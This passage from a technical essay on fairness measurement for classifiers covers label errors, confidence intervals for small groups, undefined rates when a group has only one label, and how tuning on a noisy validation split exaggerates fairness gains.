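true TPR = (1 − a) × observed TPR + a × observed FPR

The formula assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the true label is unrelated to the prediction. This is implausible for any useful classifier, since a high earner with the wrong label still has a high earner's education and working hours. It also doesn't fit the paper's own experiments, which flipped labels at random given the true label. In the invented example, the formula would change the TPRs from 0.72 and 0.575 to 0.69 and 0.55. Both are further from the true value of 0.80, and a false gap of 0.14 remains.

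#### Finding the wrong labels

A researcher could look for individual wrong labels instead of estimating an error rate. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign for this kind of bias, based on whether a classifier separates positives from negatives less well in one group than in the other. This measure rose in nearly all their datasets as they flipped more labels. But they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ.

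Adebayo and colleagues rank training rows by how much changing each label would affect a group's calibration error. When they flipped some of the labels in the newer census data, 71% of the 50 highest-ranked rows were ones they had flipped. When they ranked rows by how badly the classifier fitted them, the figure was only 11%, little or no better than picking rows at random. The first ranking could help a researcher decide which records to check by hand, but only if there is something to check them against, which Adult lacks.

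They also tried changing the labels automatically. After flipping 20% of the training labels, they reversed the labels of the top-ranked 20% of rows and trained the classifier a little more. Calibration improved in every group, and most in the smallest. However, the ranking uses the test data, so if they measured the improvement on the same data, they probably overstated it. Their proof that relabelling reduces calibration error isn't convincing either, because it shows only that an upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself may not.

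Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels may help small groups least. Adebayo and colleagues tested three such methods on an altered image dataset in which the smaller group made up 30% of the images. Calibration for the larger group stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but for the smaller group it worsened even when few labels were wrong.

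## How uncertain is a disparity measured on a small group?

Even with perfect labels, a reported gap can be wrong by chance, because a test split is only a sample. Another sample of similar people would give somewhat different rates, and rates calculated from fewer people vary more from sample to sample.

Because a TPR depends only on a group's positive members, even a fairly large group can give a poor estimate. The standard error of a TPR is roughly the typical distance between the measured value and the true one, meaning the value that an unlimited test set would give:

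standard error = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n)

Here n is the number of positive members in the test split. Unless n is very small, the measured TPR is within 1.96 standard errors of the true TPR in about 95% of samples.

Bank Marketing includes 1,997 clients who are under 25 or over 60, so a 20% test split contains about 400 of them. If they take out deposits at the dataset's overall rate of 11.7%, about 47 of the 400 are positive. With a TPR of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/47) = 0.073, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.14. The group's own rate may be higher. If it is about 26%, which is one reading of the disparate impact figure in Lale's documentation, the split contains about 103 positives and the margin falls to ±0.10.

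The table repeats the calculation for other groups, again with a 20% split and a TPR of 0.5.

| Group | Members | Positives | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 6,530 | about 2,020 | 0.02 |
| Adult, women | 3,240 | about 360 | 0.05 |
| Bank Marketing, aged 25 to 60 | 8,640 | about 1,010 | 0.03 |
| Bank Marketing, under 25 or over 60 | 400 | about 47 | 0.14 |
| Communities and Crime, "black" towns with Le Quy and colleagues' cut-off | 208 | about 23 | 0.20 |

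The rate of positive predictions uses all 400 younger and older clients, so if it is 12%, its margin is only 0.03.

The standard error of a gap combines those of the two groups:

standard error of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For the two age groups in Bank Marketing, this margin is √(0.073² + 0.016²) = 0.075. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group, so testing on more clients aged 25 to 60 would barely reduce it. Halving a margin requires four times as many positives. Reducing the smaller group's margin to 0.03 would require more than 9,000 clients under 25 or over 60, but the whole dataset has only 1,997.

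Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give a similar example in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* One group makes up 20% of the data, a fifth of each group is positive, and the groups' true TPRs are 0.95 and 0.90. Measuring that gap of 0.05 to within 0.01 would require at least 96,000 labelled people, about twice as many as Adult contains.

The standard error also does not account for wrong labels. In the earlier example where 5% of labels were wrong in each direction, the false gap of 0.15 would have a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.22. More data would narrow this interval but would not correct the error caused by the labels.

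### Intervals for small counts

The simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small counts. It can extend below 0 or above 1, and if the classifier correctly classifies every positive member of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used student records from an Ontario college to train a classifier that predicted which students would complete their programs, then applied six post-processing fairness methods. The test set had 42,138 students, but only 42 were in the "unknown gender" category, which combined nonbinary students with those who had declined to answer or had missing data. The classifier's true positive rate for this group was 0.667. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 students completed their programs and that the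 classifier correctly identified 12 of them.

One fairness method raised the TPR to 1.000, or 18 out of 18. McConvey and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the same people and measures how much the rate varies. Because all 18 predictions were right, the rate is 1.00 in every new sample, and the published interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

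| Interval (95%) | 12 of 18 found | 18 of 18 found |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.45 to 0.88 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Bootstrap, as published | 0.44 to 0.88 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.41 to 0.87 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The Wilson interval avoids the problem because it contains every possible true TPR for which the measured TPR would not be surprising, using the standard error implied by that true TPR. For example, a true TPR of 0.9 would give 18 out of 18 about 15% of the time, so the interval includes 0.9.

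The Clopper-Pearson interval follows the same logic but uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. For a TPR based on a few dozen people, either interval is reasonable. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Wilson intervals for sensitivity, the medical name for the TPR, in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging.

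Newcombe's interval for the difference between two rates combines the distances from each group's measured rate to the relevant end of its Wilson interval. (Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses a different Newcombe method, for AUC.) Before any fairness method or calibration, the Ontario classifier had a TPR of 0.931 for women, based on roughly 16,000 successful students, so the gap between women and the unknown-gender group was 0.26, with a Newcombe interval of about 0.09 to 0.49. The gap was probably real, but it could have been modest or very large.

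Three of the six fairness methods raised the group's TPR from 0.667 to 0.722, which amounts to one more student correctly predicted to succeed. The method with the perfect TPR predicted success for 34 of the 42 students, including 16 of the 24 who didn't succeed.

### Why chance makes gaps look larger

Papers usually report the absolute value of a gap. If the true TPR is the same in both groups, the signed gaps will average out to zero across samples, but the absolute gaps will average about 0.8 times the standard error of the gap, because a deviation in either direction counts as a gap.

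Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 0.8, and the test set contains 20 positives from one group and 2,000 from the other. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.16/20 + 0.16/2,000) = 0.090

The expected absolute gap is therefore 0.8 × 0.090, or about 0.07, even though the classifier treats the groups identically. For the two age groups in Bank Marketing, with a TPR of 0.5 in both, the expected gap is about 0.06. A paper could easily report either figure as a disparity that needs correcting.

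The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, because fewer samples fall on the wrong side of zero. With the same standard error of 0.090, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.11 on average, and a true gap of 0.20 would hardly change. The bias therefore matters most when a paper claims a method has nearly closed a gap.

Averaging absolute gaps over ten random splits doesn't remove the upward bias, because each gap is too high on average. Averaging the signed gaps and then taking the absolute value is better, but some error remains because the splits share many of the same records.

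The problem gets worse with more than two groups, because disparity is often summarized as the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and chance alone tends to widen that difference as the number of groups grows. If every group had 20 positives and a true TPR of 0.8, the expected difference would be about 0.10 with two groups and roughly 0.3 with sixteen.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six such summaries, including the highest-lowest difference, the average distance from the mean and the variance between groups. The paper's simulations divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A researcher could conclude that a classifier is less fair by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

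### Subtracting the noise

For the variance, the size of the bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error, and set the result to zero if it comes out negative. With only two groups, this is the same as correcting the gap as follows:

corrected gap = √(measured gap² − SE_A² − SE_B²)

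In the example with 20 and 2,000 positives, a measured gap of 0.07 would shrink to zero and a measured gap of 0.15 to about 0.12. The correction still leaves a little upward bias, because setting negative results to zero raises only estimates that were too low.

Bootstrap intervals need a second correction. The measured rates already contain one round of chance, and resampling from them adds another of about the same size. Subtracting the noise once leaves the second round in. Lum and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in simulations with 100 groups of 50 people:

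| True rates | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They then trained gradient boosted trees on 70% of Adult and used the remaining 30% to measure how much TPR varied across five racial groups and across eight ten-year age bands. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by both race and age. After the double correction, both intervals included zero.

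That result doesn't contradict all of the many papers that report racial gaps on Adult. The variance gives every group the same weight, so noisy estimates for much smaller groups can hide a well-measured difference between Black and white people. The oldest age band made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

The correction is also weakest where there is the most noise. It estimates each group's standard error from the group's measured rate. A group with one positive member has a TPR of either 0 or 1, so its estimated standard error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing for it. Lum and colleagues point out that many combinations of race and age band in Adult contain only one person.

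### Using people without labels

Another approach is to add information from people whose outcomes are unknown. A company or public agency often has predictions for thousands of people but knows the true outcome for only a few hundred. Ji and colleagues use both the predictions and the known outcomes. Their method starts with the classifier's predicted probabilities, or scores, which are often too high or too low.

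The method uses the labelled people to adjust the scores. If 60% of labelled women with scores near 0.7 are positive, an unlabelled woman with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.6 of a positive. The method fits a separate three-parameter curve for each group but assumes that the curves are related, so data from the other groups help to estimate the curve for a group with few labels. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about which values are plausible (a prior) and updates them with the data.

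Ji and colleagues tested it by hiding most of the labels in the test data. The table gives the average error in the TPR gap, in percentage points, for logistic regression with 200 labels. The middle column shows results for a simpler Bayesian method that uses only the labelled people and starts by treating all TPRs as equally plausible.

| Gap | Labels only | Labels with a prior | With unlabelled people |
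|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 15.8 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Adult, race | undefined in some samples | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 17.7 | 15.9 | 4.2 |

The errors in the first column are so large because 200 people from Adult include only about seven women with a positive label. Adding unlabelled people cut the error by more than half in every row. But with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the error in the gap by sex in Adult fell only from 13.4 points to 11.5, perhaps because the classifier's scores were wrong in ways that a three-parameter curve couldn't fix.

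Adding more unlabelled people doesn't remove such errors. Ji and colleagues found that the intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because the curves didn't quite have the right shape. The simpler Bayesian method didn't have this problem, but its estimates were much less accurate.

The results also provide little evidence about very small groups. The age groups in their version of Bank Marketing contained 45% and 55% of the clients, whereas clients under 25 or over 60 make up 4.4%. A benchmark normally has a label for every row, so there are no unlabelled people to add. The method would be more useful to a bank checking its own classifier than to a researcher comparing methods on Bank Marketing.

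### Tests that adapt to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different question of whether the data provide enough evidence of any gap at all. Many audits call a classifier unfair if a gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.1. This treats a gap measured on ten people the same as one measured on ten thousand.

Their method compares each group with everyone else by counting the positive and negative predictions on both sides. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which works like adding one imaginary positive prediction and one imaginary negative prediction to each side. A gap counts as significant if the interval excludes zero.

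They tested it on Adult, with groups defined by race, age and sex. These intervals are for the demographic parity gap, and a negative number means the model predicts a high income less often for the group than for others.

| Group in the test data | Members | Wald | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, under 18, female | 2 | −0.20 to −0.19 | −0.19 to 0.49 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −0.27 to 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
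| White, over 65, female | 210 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.12 |
| Black | 1,522 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.10 |

The Wald interval in the first row is far too narrow for two people. The model predicted a high income for neither, so the formula treats the group's rate as exactly zero. A bootstrap gave the same interval.

The Bayesian interval is more sensible, but it depends on the prior. With a flat prior, the interval for girls under 18 extends to 0.49, meaning that the model might predict a high income for about half of them, which is implausible. When Ferrara and colleagues used the training data to choose the prior, the upper end fell to between 0.00 and 0.04. The choice of prior hardly mattered for the two largest groups.

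The cut-off of 30 had little effect on the overall results. Across all groups and 20 random splits, the method found 1,097 significant gaps with a cut-off of 30 and 1,118 with a cut-off of 5.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be before any gap can be significant. If 90% of all people receive a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, to show a significant disadvantage. In a smaller group, even having no positive predictions could too easily be due to chance. About 90% of the labels in Bank Marketing are negative, so the same minimum could well apply there. For equal opportunity, the minimum would count only members whose true label is positive, and the intervals for Adult were wider under that criterion.

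#### Testing many groups

When there is no real gap, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a researcher who tests 40 combinations of race and age with no real gaps can expect about two false alarms.

Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm-Bonferroni correction to deal with this. The correction sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each gap would be if there were no real one, from smallest to largest. With 40 groups, the smallest must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the first gap has to exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.

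The measured disparity also depends on the comparison group. Ferrara and colleagues would compare young women with everyone else, including young men and older women. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares them only with people who differ on every attribute, in this case older men, so the two tests could easily disagree on the same predictions.

### Counting only the part that noise cannot explain

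A test gives only a yes or a no, so it is little help in ranking methods. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the Ontario example, the measured gap was 0.26 and the interval started at 0.09, so the significant excess was 0.09.

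To compare this score with Lum and colleagues' correction, suppose a classifier correctly identifies half of the 1,010 depositors aged 25 to 60 in a Bank Marketing test split, and 16 or 17 of the 47 who are younger or older. The intervals below use Newcombe's method.

| | 17 of 47 found | 16 of 47 found |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 95% interval | −0.01 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.28 |
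| Gap after subtracting the noise | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Significant at the 5% level? | No | Yes |
| Significant excess | 0 | 0.01 |

A difference of one client changes the result of the test but barely changes the significant excess. The significant excess is also far below the measured gap in both columns. It is a cautious lower limit, whereas the corrected gap is meant as a best estimate. Someone who reads a significant excess of 0.01 as the size of the disparity will probably underestimate the disparity badly.

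The paper also uses the idea in training. Its method, SAFER, penalises a classifier mainly for gaps larger than chance could explain, to avoid losing accuracy by removing gaps that may not exist. The experiment on Adult was deliberately difficult, with 228 intersecting groups and only 10% of the rows used for training, which left an average of 20 training rows per group, about five of them positive.

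The paper compares methods at settings that at least halved the average significant excess in TPR. SAFER had a log loss of 0.383 on Adult. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from the labels, so lower is better. A similar method that penalises all gaps had 0.411, and two others had 0.427 and 0.462. Three older methods did not halve the excess at any setting.

The danger of fitting noise is clearer on German Credit, because almost none of its TPR gaps were significant to begin with. SAFER kept its log loss near 0.53 even with a fairly strong fairness penalty. Without the part that ignores insignificant gaps, log loss rose to about 0.69, the same as a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 50%.

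These comparisons favour SAFER somewhat, since its training targets the same quantity used to evaluate it. The score also depends on the size of the test set, because testing the same classifier on fewer people widens the intervals and lowers the significant excess. Scores from papers that use different splits therefore aren't directly comparable. The intervals also don't correct for the number of groups, so some of the 228 groups would probably contribute a small excess even if no real gaps existed.

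### When "not significant" hides a real gap

The main objection to all significance-based methods is that they can miss harm to the groups with the least data. Suppose the true TPR is 0.5 for Bank Marketing clients aged 25 to 60 and 0.4 for the others. With 47 positives in the smaller group, a test at the 5% level would detect this gap only about 28% of the time. If it were the first of 40 comparisons under the Holm-Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting it would fall to about 3%.

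*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* concedes that a real disparity in a small group can remain undetected, and that SAFER then does little to reduce it. A worse-off group could therefore get less help because it is small. Leaving small groups out of the analysis has the same effect. Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size, while Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups could further marginalise the people in them.

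The tests can still detect very large harms to small groups. The gap between women and the unknown-gender students in Ontario was significant with only 18 positives. But a non-significant result in a group that small doesn't rule out moderate harms.

Ji and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a gap is small enough not to matter. Using 20 labelled clients and thousands of unlabelled ones, they estimated an 87% probability that a classifier's accuracy on Bank Marketing differed by less than 2 percentage points between age groups. This is more useful to know than whether the gap is exactly zero. But 87% is high for only 20 labels, and most of that confidence comes from assuming that the adjusted scores are right.

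Papers that report a disparity should show that it is statistically significant, because chance alone produces gaps. Significance is much less useful for judging a claim that a method has removed a disparity, since almost any gap is insignificant on a small enough test set. For that claim, the whole interval needs to be close to zero. With 47 positives and a TPR of 0.5, even a measured gap of zero has an interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, so a single 20% split of Bank Marketing can't show that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity to within 5 points for clients under 25 or over 60.

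## What can be reported for a group whose members all have the same label?

The TPR of a group with no positive labels is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. The FPR of a group with only positive labels is undefined for the same reason. One positive member is enough to calculate a TPR, but the estimate is rough.

| | Only negative labels | Only positive labels |
|---|---|---|
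| TPR | undefined | defined |
| FPR | defined | undefined |
| Rate of positive predictions | same as the FPR | same as the TPR |
| Accuracy | 1 − FPR | same as the TPR |
| Demographic parity gap | defined | defined |
| Equal opportunity gap | undefined | defined |
| Equalized odds gap | undefined | undefined |

In a bug report on GitHub, *Fairmodels produce issue for output variable as protected variable* (2022), a user of the R package fairmodels chose the label itself as the sensitive attribute, so the members of each group all had the same label. The negative group had an accuracy of 0.938, an FPR of 0.062 and no TPR. The positive group had no FPR, and its TPR, accuracy and rate of positive predictions were all 0.910. The package could calculate only 2 of its 12 metrics for both groups.

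Accuracy is still defined whether the shared label is positive or negative, but it reflects only one kind of error, so comparing it with the accuracy of a group that has both labels could be misleading.

### How often does this happen?

If a group's base rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen members are all positive is pⁿ, and the chance that they are all negative is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a base rate of 80%, ten members are all positive in 11% of splits and five members in 33%. At Bank Marketing's overall rate of 11.7%, ten clients are all negative in 29% of splits, and the chance falls below 5% at 25 clients.

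Most of the groups that papers compare are far larger than that. But in Communities and Crime, only seven "non-black" towns are high-crime under Le Quy and colleagues' cut-off. Each has an 80% chance of landing outside a 20% test split, so all seven do in 0.8⁷, or 21%, of random splits. The group then has about 190 towns in the test split, but none are high-crime, so its TPR is undefined. Over ten random splits, there is about a 90% chance of this happening at least once.

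Groups whose members all have the same label are much more common when attributes are combined. One of Ferrara and colleagues' groups contains two girls under 18. Even if each were as likely to have a positive label as women in Adult overall, both would be negative 79% of the time. Ji and colleagues got undefined rates with ordinary race groups when they used only 200 labelled people from Adult.

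The extreme case is Kim and colleagues' 1,180 combinations of attributes in Communities and Crime. The five largest together contain at least 100 of the 1,994 towns, which leaves at most 1,894 for the other 1,175. At least 456 combinations must therefore consist of a single town, and so have a single label.

#### In one split or in the whole dataset?

The "non-black" group contains seven high-crime towns, so its TPR is undefined only in splits that put none of them in the test set, and it can be computed on another split. A combination with one town has only one label in the whole dataset, so the rate that needs the other label is undefined in every split. The same may be true of Adult's respondents under 18, few of whom can have earned more than $50,000.

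A group whose members all have the same label in a dataset may have both labels in reality. Some teenagers earn more than $50,000, and a classifier has some true positive rate for them, but it can't be measured on a dataset that includes no such teenagers. Whether a group has only one label also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off for high crime were the median, many more "non-black" towns would count as high-crime, and the group would almost certainly have both labels.

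A single wrong label can also hide the problem. If one low earner in an all-negative group is mislabeled as positive, the group's TPR becomes either 0 or 1, depending entirely on the classifier's prediction for that person.

### What the software reports

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) handle undefined rates differently, and neither package handles them consistently.

| Software | Undefined rate | Result |
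|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, development version | TPR | 0 |
| Fairlearn, earlier version | TPR, when all predictions are negative too | apparently 1 |
| AIF360, older code | TPR or FPR | no check for division by zero |
| AIF360, newer interface | FPR calculated from probabilities | 0, with a warning |
| AIF360, newer interface | specificity (1 − FPR) | 0, with a warning |
| fairmodels | TPR or FPR | missing value |

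The 1 in the second row comes from how the earlier version of Fairlearn chose the positive label. Unless the user specified one, it used the largest value in the labels and predictions. If both contain only zeros, that value is 0, so every negative counts as a correctly predicted positive and the TPR is 1. The development version keeps 1 as the positive label, and its documentation shows a TPR of 0 for the same input. Upgrading could therefore change a group's TPR from 1 to 0 even if the data and classifier stay the same.

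The last two AIF360 rows contradict each other, because an FPR of 0 means that the classifier made no false alarms, while a specificity of 0 means that every negative was a false alarm. Users can set the substitute value to 0 or 1, but they have to know that they need to. The older code has no such setting. In Python's usual numerical library, dividing zero by zero gives "not a number", and so does any gap calculated from it, which is inconvenient but won't be mistaken for a measurement.

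A group with no members is a different case, for which the *Assessment* chapter of Fairlearn's user guide shows a missing value rather than a zero.

Researchers can also leave the group out. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages its significant excess only over groups for which the rate and its interval are defined. This is sensible, but the number of groups in the average can then differ between splits, so an average for "228 groups" may cover fewer.

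#### How the choice changes a ranking

Suppose two methods are tested on the same three groups, and Group C has no positive members in the test split. Method 1 has a TPR of 0.80 in Group A and 0.75 in Group B, and Method 2 has 0.60 and 0.50. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups.

| Treatment of Group C | Method 1 | Method 2 | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.05 | 0.10 | Method 1 |
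| TPR set to 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Method 2 |
| TPR set to 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Method 1 |
| Missing value kept | undefined | undefined | neither |
| Error | no result | no result | neither |

Setting the TPR to 0 is the worst of these choices. Fairlearn defines the gap as the largest group rate minus the smallest, so a zero makes the gap equal to the highest TPR. A method then looks fairer the fewer positives it finds, and one that predicts "no" for everybody gets a perfect score.

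Setting the group's undefined TPR to 1 makes the gap one minus the lowest TPR, which favours methods that predict "yes" often. This doesn't change the order of the methods here, but it could elsewhere. A method with a TPR of 0.55 in both other groups would rank below one with TPRs of 0.85 and 0.70, because their gaps would be 0.45 and 0.30.

Averaging over splits does not remove the effect. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of high-crime towns in both of Le Quy and colleagues' groups. If the software fills in a zero for a rate it can't compute, the gap is about 0.6 in the 21% of splits without a high-crime "non-black" town. Those splits alone add about 0.13 to the average gap, although the classifier treats the groups equally.

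### Empty cells in training

The same division can occur while a fairness method is training. An equal opportunity constraint compares the groups' TPRs on the training data, and each TPR is computed over that group's positive members. If a group has none, the method's behavior depends on its code.

If the code skips the cell, training goes ahead but nothing protects that group's true positives. If it lets "not a number" into the training loss, the error can spread to all the model's weights and ruin the run. If it fills in a zero, no prediction can raise the empty cell's TPR, so the classifier can equalise the groups only by lowering every other group's TPR. A constraint that all TPRs be within 0.05 of each other would then force it to miss at least 95% of positives in every other group.

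Stopping with an error is safer. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing method, picks a separate threshold for each group, and for equal opportunity it must calculate how the group's TPR changes with the threshold. Fairlearn's tests, copied in Snyk's *How to use the fairlearn.postprocessing.ThresholdOptimizer function in fairlearn*, check that the method stops and names the group if the labels are "degenerate", which presumably means all the same. A reviewer of a proposed change to Fairlearn on GitHub, *ENH WIP Arbitrary target labels instead of 0/1*, also wanted an error whenever there is only one class. The drawback is that one tiny group can stop the whole experiment, which may tempt a researcher to delete the group.

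Nearly empty cells also cause problems. If a group has only one positive member, its training TPR can only be 0 or 1. When the other groups' TPRs are 0.80, a deterministic classifier can't bring this group within 0.05 of them without changing their TPRs. A randomised classifier could predict "yes" for that one person 80% of the time, which would satisfy the constraint but wouldn't show how the classifier treats similar people.

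Kim and colleagues describe some older methods that weight each group in proportion to its size. If the weight is the number of positives in the cell, a cell with no positives gets zero weight, which amounts to skipping it. Kim and colleagues object to ignoring small groups, because equal treatment of the large combinations doesn't guarantee equal treatment of, say, men and women overall.

### What are the alternatives?

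The simplest option is to report the rate as undefined, along with the number of positive and negative members and any rates that can still be computed. Within one test split this doesn't favour any method, because whether a rate is undefined depends on the labels, not the predictions. However, there may then be no single score to rank methods by, and a group that never has a TPR may not be discussed at all.

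Merging the group with another one can produce a result that contains no information about the original group. Suppose Group B has 40 positives, of whom the classifier finds 30, and Group C has none. The merged group's TPR is 30/40, the same as Group B's, however many members Group C has. Merging does help if the other group also has few positives and the two groups are similar, but the result then describes their average.

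Stratifying the split by both group and label is better where the dataset has enough positives. Every 20% test split would then contain one or two of the seven high-crime "non-black" towns. Stratifying by label alone would put about 24 of the 122 high-crime towns in every test split, but about 21% of splits would still contain none of the seven "non-black" ones.

Stratification guarantees a value but doesn't make it reliable. A TPR measured on one town is hardly more informative than "undefined", although it looks more informative in a results table. Stratification also can't put a group's only positive member in both the training and the test data.

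Pooling the results from several splits makes better use of the same towns. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into five parts and trains five classifiers, testing each on the part it wasn't trained on. Every town is then tested exactly once. Adding up the counts from all five parts before dividing gives one TPR based on all seven towns, even if some part contains none of them. Averaging five separate TPRs wouldn't work in that case, because the TPR for that part is undefined.

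This takes five times as much training, and the result applies to a training method rather than a single classifier. The group still has only seven towns, so if the classifiers found four of them, the Wilson interval would run from 0.25 to 0.84. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions would show how much the result depends on the division, but it would still test the same seven towns.

The last option is to smooth the rate with a prior:

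smoothed TPR = (positives found + a) / (positives + a + b)

Here a is the number of imaginary positives that the classifier found, and b is the number it missed. With a flat prior both are 1, so a group with no positives gets a TPR of 0.5. In the example with two methods, this would make the gaps 0.30 for Method 1 and 0.10 for Method 2, reversing the order they have when Group C is left out. A prior centred on each method's overall TPR would give Group C a value between those of Groups A and B, and restore the original order.

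When a group has no positives, smoothing only returns the prior. Smoothing is useful when a group has a few positives and there is some reason to think that it resembles the other groups, which is how the Bayesian estimators for small groups work. For an empty cell, it is more honest to report the flat prior's 95% interval, 0.025 to 0.975, than only its midpoint.

For the seven towns, stratified cross-validation with pooled counts seems the best of these options, provided the paper also states that there are seven. For the 456 or more combinations with a single town, at least one of the two error rates should stay undefined.

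## What goes wrong when methods are tuned and compared on a noisy validation split?

The margins of error for small groups are calculated as if the researcher chose the classifier before measuring it. Usually the researcher has trained many versions and kept the one that did best on the validation split. That version often did best partly by luck, so its fairness gap on the validation split tends to be smaller than its true gap.

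### What do researchers choose on the validation split?

Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how heavily they penalise a gap. A heavier penalty usually narrows the gap and costs some accuracy, so someone has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, do this with a weighted score:

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

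With α = 0.75, performance counts three times as much as fairness. They score every candidate on the validation split and keep the one with the highest score.

The fairness part of such a score can be much noisier than the performance part. In Bank Marketing, a 20% split has about 9,000 clients but only about 47 depositors who are under 25 or over 60. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.003, while that of the TPR gap is about 0.075. If the score gives accuracy a weight of 0.75 and fairness, measured as one minus the gap, a weight of 0.25, the gap adds 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.019 of noise and accuracy adds 0.75 × 0.003 = 0.002. The candidate with the best score may therefore be the one whose gap was small by chance.

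Researchers also choose decision thresholds, the probabilities above which a classifier predicts "yes". Some post-processing methods set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the TPR for clients aged 25 to 60 is 0.80, and a researcher lowers the threshold for the other clients until the classifier finds 38 of the 47 depositors among them. The gap is now almost zero, but the researcher has fitted the threshold to those 47 people. With another 47 depositors from the same population, the absolute gap would average about 0.07.

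Many papers then plot accuracy against the fairness gap for every setting and highlight the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. Drawing the frontier from the same noisy measurements favors settings that scored well by chance, which makes the whole method look better than it is. Cruz and colleagues avoid this by picking models on the validation split and plotting those models' results on the test split.

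Choosing when to stop training can raise the same problem. Han and colleagues found that the fairness gap fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular data, so stopping at the step with the smallest gap would mean choosing among many noisy measurements. They instead stopped once the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, fell below a fixed level.

### How misleading is the smallest gap?

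Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true gap of 0.10, and measures each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The smallest measured gap is therefore about:

0.10 − 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

The chosen setting was never better than the others, so on fresh data its gap returns to 0.10 on average and the apparent nine-tenths reduction from tuning disappears.

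| Settings tried | Smallest measured gap, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 100 | −0.03 |

These gaps are signed, so the best of 100 settings appears to favour the other group. The smallest absolute gap among 20 settings would be about 0.02.

With real settings, the errors are less independent than this, because every setting is evaluated on the same validation rows and similar classifiers tend to misclassify the same people. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the smallest of the 20 gaps would average 0.06 instead of 0.01. The selection effect would be smaller, but the measurements would be no more accurate, because all 20 gaps would tend to be too high or too low together.

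Tuning does help when settings differ in how fair they are, as they usually do. Suppose the true gaps have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.03. The smallest of 20 measured gaps averages 0.02, while the true gap of that setting averages 0.06, so half of the apparent improvement over the mean is real.

### Wrong validation labels favour the wrong setting

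A larger validation split reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. In the earlier invented example, the two groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, both have an FPR of 0.1, and 5% of labels are wrong in each direction.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True TPR, Group A | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| True TPR, Group B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True gap | 0 | 0.17 |
| TPR on recorded labels, Group A | 0.72 | 0.57 |
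| TPR on recorded labels, Group B | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Gap on recorded labels | 0.15 | less than 0.01 |

Setting 1 treats the groups equally and finds more of Group A's positives. Setting 2 looks fairer on the recorded labels because it misses enough people in Group A to match the artificially low figure for Group B. It also has the better weighted score with α = 0.75, since its smaller recorded gap outweighs its lower accuracy. With a very large split, the researcher would choose Setting 2 almost every time, though chance might occasionally lead them to Setting 1 in a small one.

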